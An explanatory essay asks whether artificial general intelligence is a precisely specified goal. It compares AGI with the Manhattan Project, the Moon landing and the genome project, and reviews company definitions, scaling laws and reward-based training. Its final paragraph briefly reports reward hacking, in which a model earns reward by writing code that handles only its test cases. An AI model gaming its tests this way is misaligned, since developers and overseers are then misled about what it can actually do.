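# Is artificial general intelligence a technically specified goal, and how can the term be made measurable?

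## What is artificial general intelligence, and what must a definition of it fix?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system with abilities as broad as a human's, at or above some human level. It contrasts with narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess or only recognise faces. Most people who use the term would accept this description, but they disagree about how broad the abilities must be and which human level counts. The disagreement matters in practice because several of the largest technology companies have made AGI a stated aim. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating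 Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes, so nobody can check whether they are right.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each set off an arms race. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could stand in for a human mind at almost every stage of industrial or military work. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

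The term spread by another route. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he found this title too controversial, asked friends for alternatives and took up a suggestion from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind. But Peter Voss, who wrote a chapter, told an interviewer for Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the name together. Goertzel learned of the 1997 paper only some years later. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he said that Gubrud had used the term "in passing", though the paper contains a full definition.

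Goertzel decided against calling the book "Strong AI", a term that the inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured, because it implied that every existing system was "weak" and because the philosopher John Searle had already given it another meaning, to do with whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General intelligence" recalled psychology's general factor, or *g*, the statistical factor that accounts for why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel acknowledged the term's flaws, writing that no real system would ever be totally general and that nobody had a clear idea what "intelligence" meant outside abstract mathematics (Legg had helped to collect more than seventy definitions of it).

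*Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) instead defines general intelligence as the ability to learn anything in principle, and identifies it by a system's capacity to acquire knowledge and skills, however few the system starts with. So within about five years people had tied the term to replacing human workers, to a psychologist's measure of mental ability and to learning. A system could do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

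The research field that grew up around the book never agreed on what AGI is. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an introduction that the computer scientist Pei Wang still updates, records a workshop of about 40 researchers in 2006, conferences from 2008 and a journal from 2009, but no consensus. The participants mostly shared the complaint that AI had split into special-purpose subfields, and the added "G" stood for the original ambition to build a thinking machine. In their introduction to a volume on the field's foundations, Wang and Goertzel included the precise definition of AGI among the field's research topics.

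That position is reasonable for a research programme, which can start with a vague concept and refine it along the way, but more awkward for a company with something to deliver. According to O'Brien's *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence* (2024), DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, was among the first to set out explicitly to build AGI. OpenAI followed in 2015 and Meta in January 2024, and at Amazon the head scientist for the voice assistant Alexa became head scientist for AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told O'Brien that AGI was "a serious, though ill-defined, concept". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in TRT World's *What's AGI, the AI frontier that promises super-intelligence in machines?*, thinks the differences between definitions hardly mattered while AGI was far away but start to matter as systems get closer.

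### Breadth, level and superintelligence

The term combines two properties that can vary separately. Breadth is the range of things a system can do, and level is how well it does them. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, September 2026) contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else, with the first large language models (systems that learn by predicting the next word of a text), which were general but could barely form a sentence.

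Much of the argument over whether AGI already exists comes from people weighting these properties differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, emphasizes breadth. He told Musser that AGI arrived with language models, since a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of requests. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, replies that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet first. His objection is to how the system learned, so he could make it even if he agreed about everything the system can do.

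Breadth can mean several things. Wang distinguishes systems that can solve every problem humans can solve, systems that can solve every problem a computer could in principle solve, and systems that can at least attempt any problem they can represent. Definitions also differ on when the ability must be present. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI need only have the potential to solve any problem, "given proper experience". By that standard, a school-leaver who cannot remove an appendix is still generally intelligent, because she could learn to. Many later definitions count only what a system can do when it is tested.

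Superintelligence is a higher level of AI, one that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Hinton uses AGI for AI at least as good as humans at nearly everything cognitive, and superintelligence for AGIs that are better than humans. METR's *AGI*, an overview of definitions from a non-profit that tests AI systems, likewise treats superintelligence as a possible later development, more capable at intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans. Other writers use the terms interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, equates them in the phrase "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)" and defines both as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities. Someone who uses AGI in this sense will date its arrival later than Hinton would, even if both expect exactly the same technology.

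Carelessness is only part of the explanation. Gubrud argued in 1997 that because computers calculate faster than people, do not tire and can run in many copies, a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it. He expected AI to bypass human equivalence altogether. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Current systems have what researchers call a jagged profile, far above humans at some tasks and far below them at others. Under a definition that requires human level everywhere, such a system would become AGI only when its weakest ability reached human level, and by then it would be superhuman in many respects.

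### From a dictionary definition to a test

"An AI system with abilities as broad as a human's" is a dictionary definition of artificial general intelligence. It gives the meaning of the term but no way to tell whether a particular system qualifies. An operational definition states a procedure by which competent people could decide whether it does.

To take driving as a comparison, a dictionary might define a good driver as one who drives safely and skilfully. An operational definition might be someone who passes a forty-minute test on public roads, with an examiner in the car, by making no serious faults and at most fifteen minor ones. Two examiners working independently should then usually reach the same verdict. The written theory test is closer to what AI researchers call a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Its scores rank the candidates, but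 somebody still has to decide what score, if any, makes a good driver.

A success criterion is the observable result that counts as having reached a goal, so it depends on whose goal it is. In the case of a driving test, the learner's criterion is getting a licence, but the ministry that introduced the test may judge success by whether road deaths fall.

Suppose a learner driver memorises the answers to the theory test, gets full marks and then stalls at the first junction. The score was exact and any two markers would agree on it, but it was a poor guide to the learner's driving. The test lacks construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. This does little harm with most human candidates, because people who know the rules have usually practised driving too, and examiners rely on that link.

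Evidence that a test is valid for people does not automatically show that it is valid for AI. A language model can pass a bar exam after training on an enormous amount of legal text, but passing is weaker evidence that the model could look after a client for six months than it would be for a law graduate.

An exact criterion can also fail to measure general ability. METR lists one definition based on economic effect, under which AGI is AI that generates $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check that, but a company might earn the money from a narrow product that sold extremely well, or build a very capable system and lose money on it. The figure is therefore a weak measure of general ability, though it could serve an investor as a success criterion.

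### Six questions, and the phrase "human-level AI"

"Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" sounds nearly operational. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that it hides at least three choices: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. (The preprint goes on to score rival definitions with a scheme that still awaits independent testing, but the observation does not depend on the scores.) It also asks who has the authority to certify the result. Two more gaps need filling, the level required and the way of combining many results into one. An operational definition of AGI therefore has to answer six questions:

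1. Which tasks or abilities count?
2. Which humans are the reference group, that is, the people with whom the system is compared?
3. What level must the system reach relative to that group?
4. Under what conditions does it work: how much time, which tools, at what cost?
5. What is the aggregation rule, which turns scores on many tasks or abilities into one verdict?
6. Who judges?

The term "human-level AI" leaves all of these questions open. It does not specify whether the tasks include physical work, so it is unclear whether a system that can draft a contract but cannot fix a pipe qualifies.

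A definition that requires "human-level" performance must specify whether the standard is the median adult or skilled workers in each field. The median adult cannot translate Finnish into Korean, draft a patent or read a chest X-ray. By that standard, almost any system that makes a passable attempt at such work is above human level, and adding more specialised tasks favours the machine more. If the standard is skilled workers in each field, no human has ever met it, because nobody is a translator, a patent attorney and a radiologist at once.

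A definition that specifies which people to compare a system with must still set the level of performance. It might require the system to match the average radiologist or the best one, and to do so 90% or 99% of the time.

Test conditions alone can determine whether a system meets a definition. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an AI system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goals for itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness (the software around a model during a test, which controls what it sees, remembers and can do). The AGI Society reports that the same model scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A definition that required a score of 90% without specifying the harness would not settle whether the model qualifies.

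When a system's abilities are uneven, whether it qualifies as AGI can depend more on the aggregation rule applied after testing than on the test scores. For example, a human reference group might score 70 on each of five abilities, while a system scores 100 on four and 0 on the fifth, say long-term memory. The system passes if the rule compares averages, because its average is 80, or if the rule requires beating the humans on most abilities. It fails if the rule requires at least 70 on every ability, however much its four strong abilities improve.

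O'Brien reported in 2024 that OpenAI had left its own board to decide when its systems "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A criterion is not wrong just because whoever set it profits from the verdict, as Aguilera Briones concedes, but their independence is compromised, much like that of a firm that writes the safety standard for its own products.

If each of the six questions had only two possible answers, there would already be 2⁶ = 64 different definitions, and someone could call any of them "human-level AI". Two people using different definitions can therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it has reached human level.

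More careful wording narrows the range of possible meanings. METR defines AGI as AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work" and does it as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that last months. This specifies the kind of work, the rough level of performance and how long the work may last. It doesn't specify whether "the vast majority" is a share of occupations, hours or wages, how much the automation may cost, or who would certify that a system qualifies. The definition is precise enough for METR's purpose of discussing the possible effects of AGI, but a contract that depended on it would need to specify these points too.

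## What made the atomic bomb a precisely specified goal, and is AGI like it?

People who want a government to pursue AGI often call for a new Manhattan Project, after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein found calls for one almost every week, for causes including cancer, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. He complained that the phrase ought to mean more than a big government investment. It could mean a project with a goal that engineers can work towards and recognise when they reach it. The bomb project had such a goal, and its history is well enough documented to serve as a standard for AGI.

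### What Los Alamos set out to build

In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber lectured to about fifty scientists at the secret laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, and his colleague Edward Condon wrote up the lectures as the laboratory's first technical report. Whitney Spivey's *The Los Alamos Primer* (2023), an article about that report, gives Serber's opening statement of the object, which was "to produce a practical military weapon in the form of a bomb". Its energy was to come from a chain reaction of fast neutrons in materials that physicists already knew could undergo fission. (In fission, a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these can split further nuclei.)

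Serber's statement excludes a reactor that gives off its energy over months, a conventional bomb packed with radioactive dust, and a device too large for any army to move. It left open the choice of material, the size of the explosion and the design. METR's definition of AGI, by contrast, describes what a system should be able to do and leaves open the process inside it. This is a legitimate way to set a goal, just as a customer can order a faster ship without caring about the engine, but engineers can't use it to calculate how much of any resource they will need.

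Serber could name the process because most of the physics was already known. Physicists had discovered the neutron in 1932 and fission at the end of 1938. According to Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project to the Manhattan Project*, theorists had worked out the essentials by about the summer of 1942, and the biggest remaining obstacle was separating the rare form of uranium a bomb needed from the common form.

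John Lestone, a scientist at Los Alamos today, was too generous when he told Spivey that "They knew it all in 1943." By his own estimate, perhaps a microgram of plutonium, the other candidate material, existed at the time of the lectures. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the project, remembered a good deal of guesswork. In *Groves on Making the Bomb*, he recalled that in June 1942 only theoretical reasoning supported the hope of turning uranium into plutonium in a reactor. Experimental proof came on 2 December, weeks after the decision to go ahead with the process at full speed.

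### Estimates that missed by large factors

The quantities were much less certain than the principles. In his 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, quoted by the Library of Congress (2020), Albert Einstein warned that atomic bombs might be "too heavy for transportation by air", though a boat might carry one into an enemy port. Two years later a British group, the MAUD Committee, was far more optimistic. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 (the rare form) would be enough for an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years, although it took four.

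In November 1941 an American committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction, was between 2 and 100 kilograms. Despite this uncertainty, the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* describes the project as having, by the spring of 1942, "a clear goal, plenty of money, but too little time".

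The estimates kept changing after that. In the summer of 1942, a group of theorists under Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of Los Alamos, concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much material as people had thought six months earlier, according to Atomic Archive's *The Luminaries Report From Berkeley*. In July 1943, three months after Serber's lectures, Oppenheimer warned that it would need three times as much as previously estimated.

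Groves had already learned how uncertain such estimates were. In October 1942 he asked Compton's senior scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate of the amount of material needed was. He expected to hear 25 or 50 per cent, but they told him it was correct within a factor of ten, so an estimate of a hundred pounds could mean ten pounds or a thousand. He compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests. The budget was also uncertain. Wellerstein reports that Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the early work for Roosevelt, guessed in December 1942 that the bomb would cost $400 million, and the final bill was about $2 billion.

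The goal was still precise. Groves and his staff always knew what the material was for, even though they were badly wrong about how much they needed. The scientists were estimating a quantity that their theory defined, in shared units, and better measurements would narrow the range. Groves could also act on a correction. After Oppenheimer's warning of July 1943, he agreed to build a new plant that in effect doubled one of the uranium separation complexes, according to Atomic Archive's *Warning From Los Alamos*.

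### The test in the desert

The first test took place at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Some scientists still doubted that the device would explode. According to the Department of Energy's *The Trinity Test*, Oppenheimer had bet ten dollars against a month of his colleague George Kistiakowsky's pay that it would not. Eleanor Hutterer's *Revising Trinity* (2022) reports that predictions of the yield, the total energy released, ranged from less than one kiloton of TNT to 45 kilotons.

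Nobody needed to measure the yield to know that the device had worked. The explosion vaporised the tower that held it and knocked Kistiakowsky to the ground more than five miles away. He got up and claimed the ten dollars Oppenheimer owed him. The yield took much longer to establish. Enrico Fermi dropped slips of paper into the blast wave and estimated 10 kilotons from how far they moved. The official figure was 18.6 kilotons in 1945 and 21 from 1963, about four times what most people at Los Alamos had predicted. Hutterer describes a 2021 assessment that puts it at 24.8.

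The goal had no exact threshold. If the yield had been a few hundred tons, the staff could have argued about whether they had a "practical military weapon", but the actual explosion was far too large for that to be in doubt. Trinity also tested only the plutonium design. There was enough uranium for only one uranium bomb, so most of it left for the Pacific two days before Trinity without a full test, and the bomb was first detonated in the attack on Hiroshima.

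### Would people agree that AGI had arrived?

Two essays compare AGI with this history directly. Joseph Martin and Marta Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, which the website 3 Quarks Daily published on 5 August 2019, list five differences:

1. The hard science behind the bomb came before the project.
2. The technical problem was narrow and clear.
3. Emigration from Europe and wartime conscription had gathered the leading experts in one effort.
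4. The level of investment was unprecedented.
5. The scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first.

In a May 2025 essay on their site AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say the atomic bomb was a sensible milestone for two reasons. It was observable, meaning there could be no doubt whether the project had reached its goal, and its impact was immediate. They argue that neither will be true of AGI.

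The two essays agree that AGI would be harder to recognise than a working atomic bomb. Martin and Halina write that everyone on the project knew after the Trinity test that they had succeeded, whereas researchers do not even agree on how they would recognise AGI. They point to the study of animal minds, where scientists have long disputed which tests reveal sophisticated thought. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI and the business professor Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged AGI", while others thought the improvement marginal.

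They then imagine a much more competent successor built in the same way. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and beat any human. It would plausibly satisfy several definitions of AGI. Yet it could not learn a new skill from experience unless its developers updated its training, and it would probably fail at many real jobs. People who watched the same performance would disagree about whether it was AGI, as they did about GPT-6 Astra.

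This argument has a limit, which the Trinity test illustrates. The explosion was far beyond any borderline case of a working bomb. Similarly, if an AI system ran whole companies unaided for years, most disputes over the definition of AGI would probably stop. The lack of a clear definition is a problem in the long period before that, which includes current systems and in which companies have reasons to announce success early.

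Martin and Halina accept that narrow AI does not have this problem, because its criterion is usually clear (often to beat the best human at one task). A committee could therefore list many narrow tasks, choose a rule for combining the results, and define AGI as passing the resulting test. Anyone could then check whether a system had passed, but the test might lack construct validity, meaning that a pass might not show general intelligence. The builders of the bomb did not face that problem, because the explosion they tested for was itself the goal.

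### Are the principles of intelligence unknown?

The first difference Martin and Halina identified has held up less well. They wrote that researchers did not understand the principles behind intelligence, biological or artificial, and that a crash programme in such a field would be a much riskier investment than the bomb. Since then researchers have published scaling laws, which describe how a model's error at predicting text regularly varies with the computing power and data used to train it. Developers can use these laws to forecast a larger model's error before they train it. The essay did not anticipate this advance in predictability.

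A scaling law still falls short of what the physicists had in 1942. Their theory implied that an explosive chain reaction required a critical mass of material, so they had a definite quantity to estimate, even though their estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. A scaling law gives a curve for prediction error but no comparable threshold. No accepted theory identifies the error at which a model becomes generally intelligent, or shows that such a point exists.

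People can reach a goal before they understand the principles behind it. Engineers built useful steam engines well before physicists had worked out thermodynamics. But those engineers could see whether an engine was pumping water out of the mine, and AGI developers who work ahead of theory depend even more on a good test of the result.

### Money, people and urgency

The remaining three differences concern how the project ran, and the one about money is out of date. Martin and Halina put the cost of the bomb at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars, and thought AI might attract that much worldwide over several decades. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, according to a Financial Times tally made after that year's first-quarter results and reported by Tom's Hardware. Even allowing for inflation since 2019, that is more than fifteen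 times the total cost of the bomb.

The sums are not strictly comparable, because four rival companies are spending the money and much of it goes on data centres that also serve ordinary customers. The essay's point about a single coordinated project therefore still holds. Like these companies, the bomb project put most of its money into industrial plant. Wellerstein calculates that the sites producing the explosive material took around 80% of the total, and Los Alamos only 4%. But Groves sized his plants using an estimate, though a poor one, of the material each bomb would need. Companies can size data centres by the demand they expect from paying customers, but they have no comparable figure for AGI.

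AI experts are still scattered. Kapoor and Narayanan count hundreds of thousands of AI technologists, mostly in private companies, and conclude that no country could keep its methods secret for long. Secrecy was imperfect in the 1940s too, when Soviet spies deeply penetrated the bomb project.

Urgency has changed the most. Talk of a race with China is now common in Washington, though Martin and Halina doubted that AI could ever inspire the fear that drove the bomb scientists, because as a technical project it lacked the bomb's specificity. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, describes a widespread fear among defence specialists that falling behind in AI would mean losing catastrophically to China. He also finds definitions of AGI "all over the map", so people can evidently feel great urgency about a goal that nobody has specified.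 But urgency doesn't show that a threat is real. Lindsay thinks that companies and contractors have an interest in inflating the threat, and he puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero. The scientists feared a German bomb, but according to Wellerstein, Germany explored the idea and never committed the people or resources to produce one.

### What a working device would change

Kapoor and Narayanan's second feature, immediate impact, matters less than observability for specifying a goal, but it explains why the bomb was worth treating as a milestone. Japan offered to surrender within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although historians still debate how much the bombs contributed to that decision. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect AGI to have such a sudden impact, because businesses and institutions have usually taken decades to adapt to a new general-purpose technology.

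Part of this contrast comes from how the goals were set. Serber's goal of a "practical military weapon" already required the bomb to be useful, and the MAUD Committee had considered whether existing aircraft could carry it. When the bomb worked, an air force was ready to drop it. Many definitions of AGI describe how a system performs in tests but leave out the institutions, such as hospitals or ministries, that would have to use it. A system could therefore fully meet one of these definitions and change little for years.

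Even the bomb's specification covered only the device, not its use. Wellerstein describes how the bomb's purpose shifted during the work, from deterring a German bomb to attacking Japan, while the device the staff had to build stayed the same. A group of physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use it as a weapon of war, in what became known as the Franck Report, but did not succeed. The builders' lack of control over use is the one similarity Martin and Halina find between AI and the bomb. The Manhattan Project was plainly a success only if the criterion was producing a working device, and they expect the builders of AI to have just as little say over how others use it.

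### The Moon, the genome and cancer

Other large projects show that goals can be specified to different degrees. In 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. The goal named a result and a deadline, and in July 1969 anyone with a television could follow the outcome. The landing had far less immediate effect on the world than the bomb, and as Wellerstein notes, many Americans at the time thought it an extravagant piece of Cold War propaganda. People who held that view could still agree that the landing had happened.

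The Human Genome Project aimed to read the whole sequence of human DNA, but the methods of the 1990s could not read some highly repetitive stretches. The participants therefore agreed on a convention for what counted as "finished" sequence, which allowed at most one error in 10,000 letters and tolerated gaps that existing methods could not close. They declared the project complete in 2003 with several hundred gaps remaining, and another consortium published an essentially gapless human genome only in 2022.

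The genome standard approximated something that existed independently of it. Everybody knew what a complete sequence would be, so they could say how much was missing in 2003. Experts could agree on a similar threshold for AGI, but people disagree about what that threshold would approximate.

The "war on cancer", which President Nixon launched in 1971, had no such endpoint. Wellerstein observes that it looks like a failure because cancer still kills so many people, but that this may be unfair, since doctors can now treat many cancers and researchers have learned a great deal. Cancer is many diseases, and researchers can use survival rates to measure progress against each of them, but those rates don't define when the war would be over. AGI most resembles this case, because benchmarks measure progress on individual abilities but there is no agreed point at which to stop.

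### What governments have asked for

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. MeriTalk reported that the commission described AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

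This description settles two of the six questions an operational definition has to settle. The reference group is the sharpest human minds, and the aggregation rule is that the system must win at everything. But the description's two halves set different levels, because the second amounts to superintelligence. A system that equalled humans in every domain would meet the first half and fail the second. The description also lacks a list of tasks, test conditions and a judge.

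The commission was clearer about means. It asked Congress for multiyear contracting authority and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, according to a passage that readers quoted in the online discussion *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024). The commission gave no specific funding plans, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*.

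When Axios (2025) asked what the project would entail, Commissioner Michael Kuiken said that it had to consist of contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He added that the bomb and the Moon landing had also been contracts with industry. He is right that contractors mattered, but the companies that built plants for Groves knew what their plants had to produce. An official drafting a contract for AGI would first have to decide what the government was buying.

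The Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime laboratories, has since taken up the comparison. An opinion piece on ZNetwork criticised the department for a social media post that called for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which it likened to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the department to build a computing platform for science, on which researchers would train models on federal data and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. An inspector could check whether such a platform was running, which no one could do for the commission's AGI, but the platform could run without any system on it being generally intelligent.

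## What do AI developers aim at in practice?

The companies that would carry out a government AGI project have published their own aims, but most of these concern who should benefit from the technology, and an engineer could not derive a test from them. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Google DeepMind's is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Microsoft's mission, to empower every person and organisation on the planet to achieve more, does not mention AI.

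### The systems the companies describe

The companies' other documents and their leaders' statements describe AGI more specifically. OpenAI's charter sets the standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. A Google DeepMind post on safety from April 2025 describes AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, set a higher bar in interviews that year, requiring all the cognitive abilities humans have.

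Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told The Verge in January 2024 that he had no pithy definition of general intelligence. By July 2025 Meta was aiming at superintelligence, which he defined for investors as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very capable systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, that stay under human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he described in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

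The table sets these descriptions against the six questions that an operational definition has to answer.

| Company and aim | Tasks | Reference group | Level | Conditions | Aggregation | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: AGI | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | Outperform | High autonomy | Most | Its own board, as of 2024 |
| Google DeepMind: AGI | Cognitive tasks | "Humans" | At least equal | Open | Most | Open |
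| Anthropic: powerful AI | Fields such as biology, programming and writing | Nobel Prize winners | Smarter | A remote worker's tools, tasks lasting up to weeks | Most relevant fields | Open |
| Meta: superintelligence | Everything human intelligence does | "Human intelligence" | Surpass | Open | All | Open |
| Microsoft: humanist superintelligence | Chosen problems, such as diagnosis | Varies with the problem | Varies with the problem | Human control | Open | Open |

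Amodei's description is the fullest. He adds that powerful AI could run as millions of copies and work at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. An inspector could check the tools, the copies and the speed. Checking whether a system was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner would be much harder and would require a new test, because the Nobel committees reward a particular achievement and do not measure how clever the winner is at anything else.

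OpenAI has also tried dividing progress towards AGI into stages. TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale for measuring how smart their AI models* describes an internal scale from July 2024, with chatbots at Level 1, systems that can match a person with a PhD at solving basic problems at Level 2, and systems that can do the work of entire organisations at Level 5. The scale ranks kinds of ability, but as TechRadar describes it, it doesn't set a score for moving up a level.

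### Leaders who doubt the term

Several leaders of AI companies have said that AGI is a poor name for what they are building. Amodei wrote in the same 2024 essay that he found the term imprecise and burdened by its associations with science fiction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". A month later he called AGI "a weakly defined term", and in August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term" because companies and people defined it differently.

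In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said he would look instead for the world economy growing at 10% a year. Statisticians could check that, but like a profit target, it measures economic effect rather than general ability.

OpenAI has kept using the term "AGI" despite Altman's doubts. In September 2026 it still wrote of "safe and beneficial AGI", and in the same month its president said he thought AGI had arrived.

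### Prediction error and the law that forecasts it

Engineers who train models work with much more exact quantities. In the first stage of training a language model, called pre-training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The average error over many tokens is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to reduce this loss.

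In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula for forecasting the loss, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and a model of unlimited size, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

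DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. With about the same computing power, the team could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.94. They built that model, Chinchilla, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%. The formula predicted the small fall in loss, but nobody could have used it to calculate the rise of seven or eight points in the exam score.

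In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the original charts and obtained different constants, including 0.37 for β, but the equation kept its form. In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that the era of pre-training was ending because developers had run out of internet text. Nathan Lambert, who trains models at the Allen Institute for AI, told Timothy Lee in the interview *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models* that Sutskever had meant the end of pre-training "as we know it".

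OpenAI has since published its own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of the company's models on one fixed dataset. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* identifies the dataset as a snapshot of the company's own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the losses were calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

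Pachocki proposes this measure as a shared benchmark for general intelligence but grants that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 and writes that he does not know what they will be.

A model's abilities can also grow while its loss stays flat. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimates that over the same period OpenAI's models went from completing programming tasks that take a human programmer about four minutes to completing ones that take about six hours. These estimates are very noisy, and the loss may look flat partly because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens.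 But a ninetyfold increase is too large for noise to explain. Pachocki himself notes that letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly increases its abilities without reducing its loss.

Defining AGI as human-level next-token prediction would not help either, because systems that could do very little met that standard years ago. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, 2022) tested people on the task and found them worse at it than even small models of the time.

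Pachocki proposes that companies agree on levels of loss they will not go below until they can monitor their models better. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not set a first limit or a date, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Even if they were comparable, an agreed limit would mark the point where developers had to stop and check, and a system could reach it without being AGI.

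### Reward and benchmark scores

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the progress that the loss does not show. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Formally, the developer looks for the parameters that maximise the average of *r*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is a task from the training set, *y* is the model's attempt and *r* is the reward. In mathematics, the reward might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For conversation, the reward usually comes from a second model that imitates human preferences.

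The research institute Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning around the same time, but the timing alone does not prove that this shift caused the faster rise.

Reward is as exact as loss, but its meaning depends on the tasks and grader the developer chooses. The mathematics applies equally to a training set of chess problems and one that covers every profession. A model can earn reward without the ability the developer wanted, for instance by writing a program that handles only the cases in its tests.

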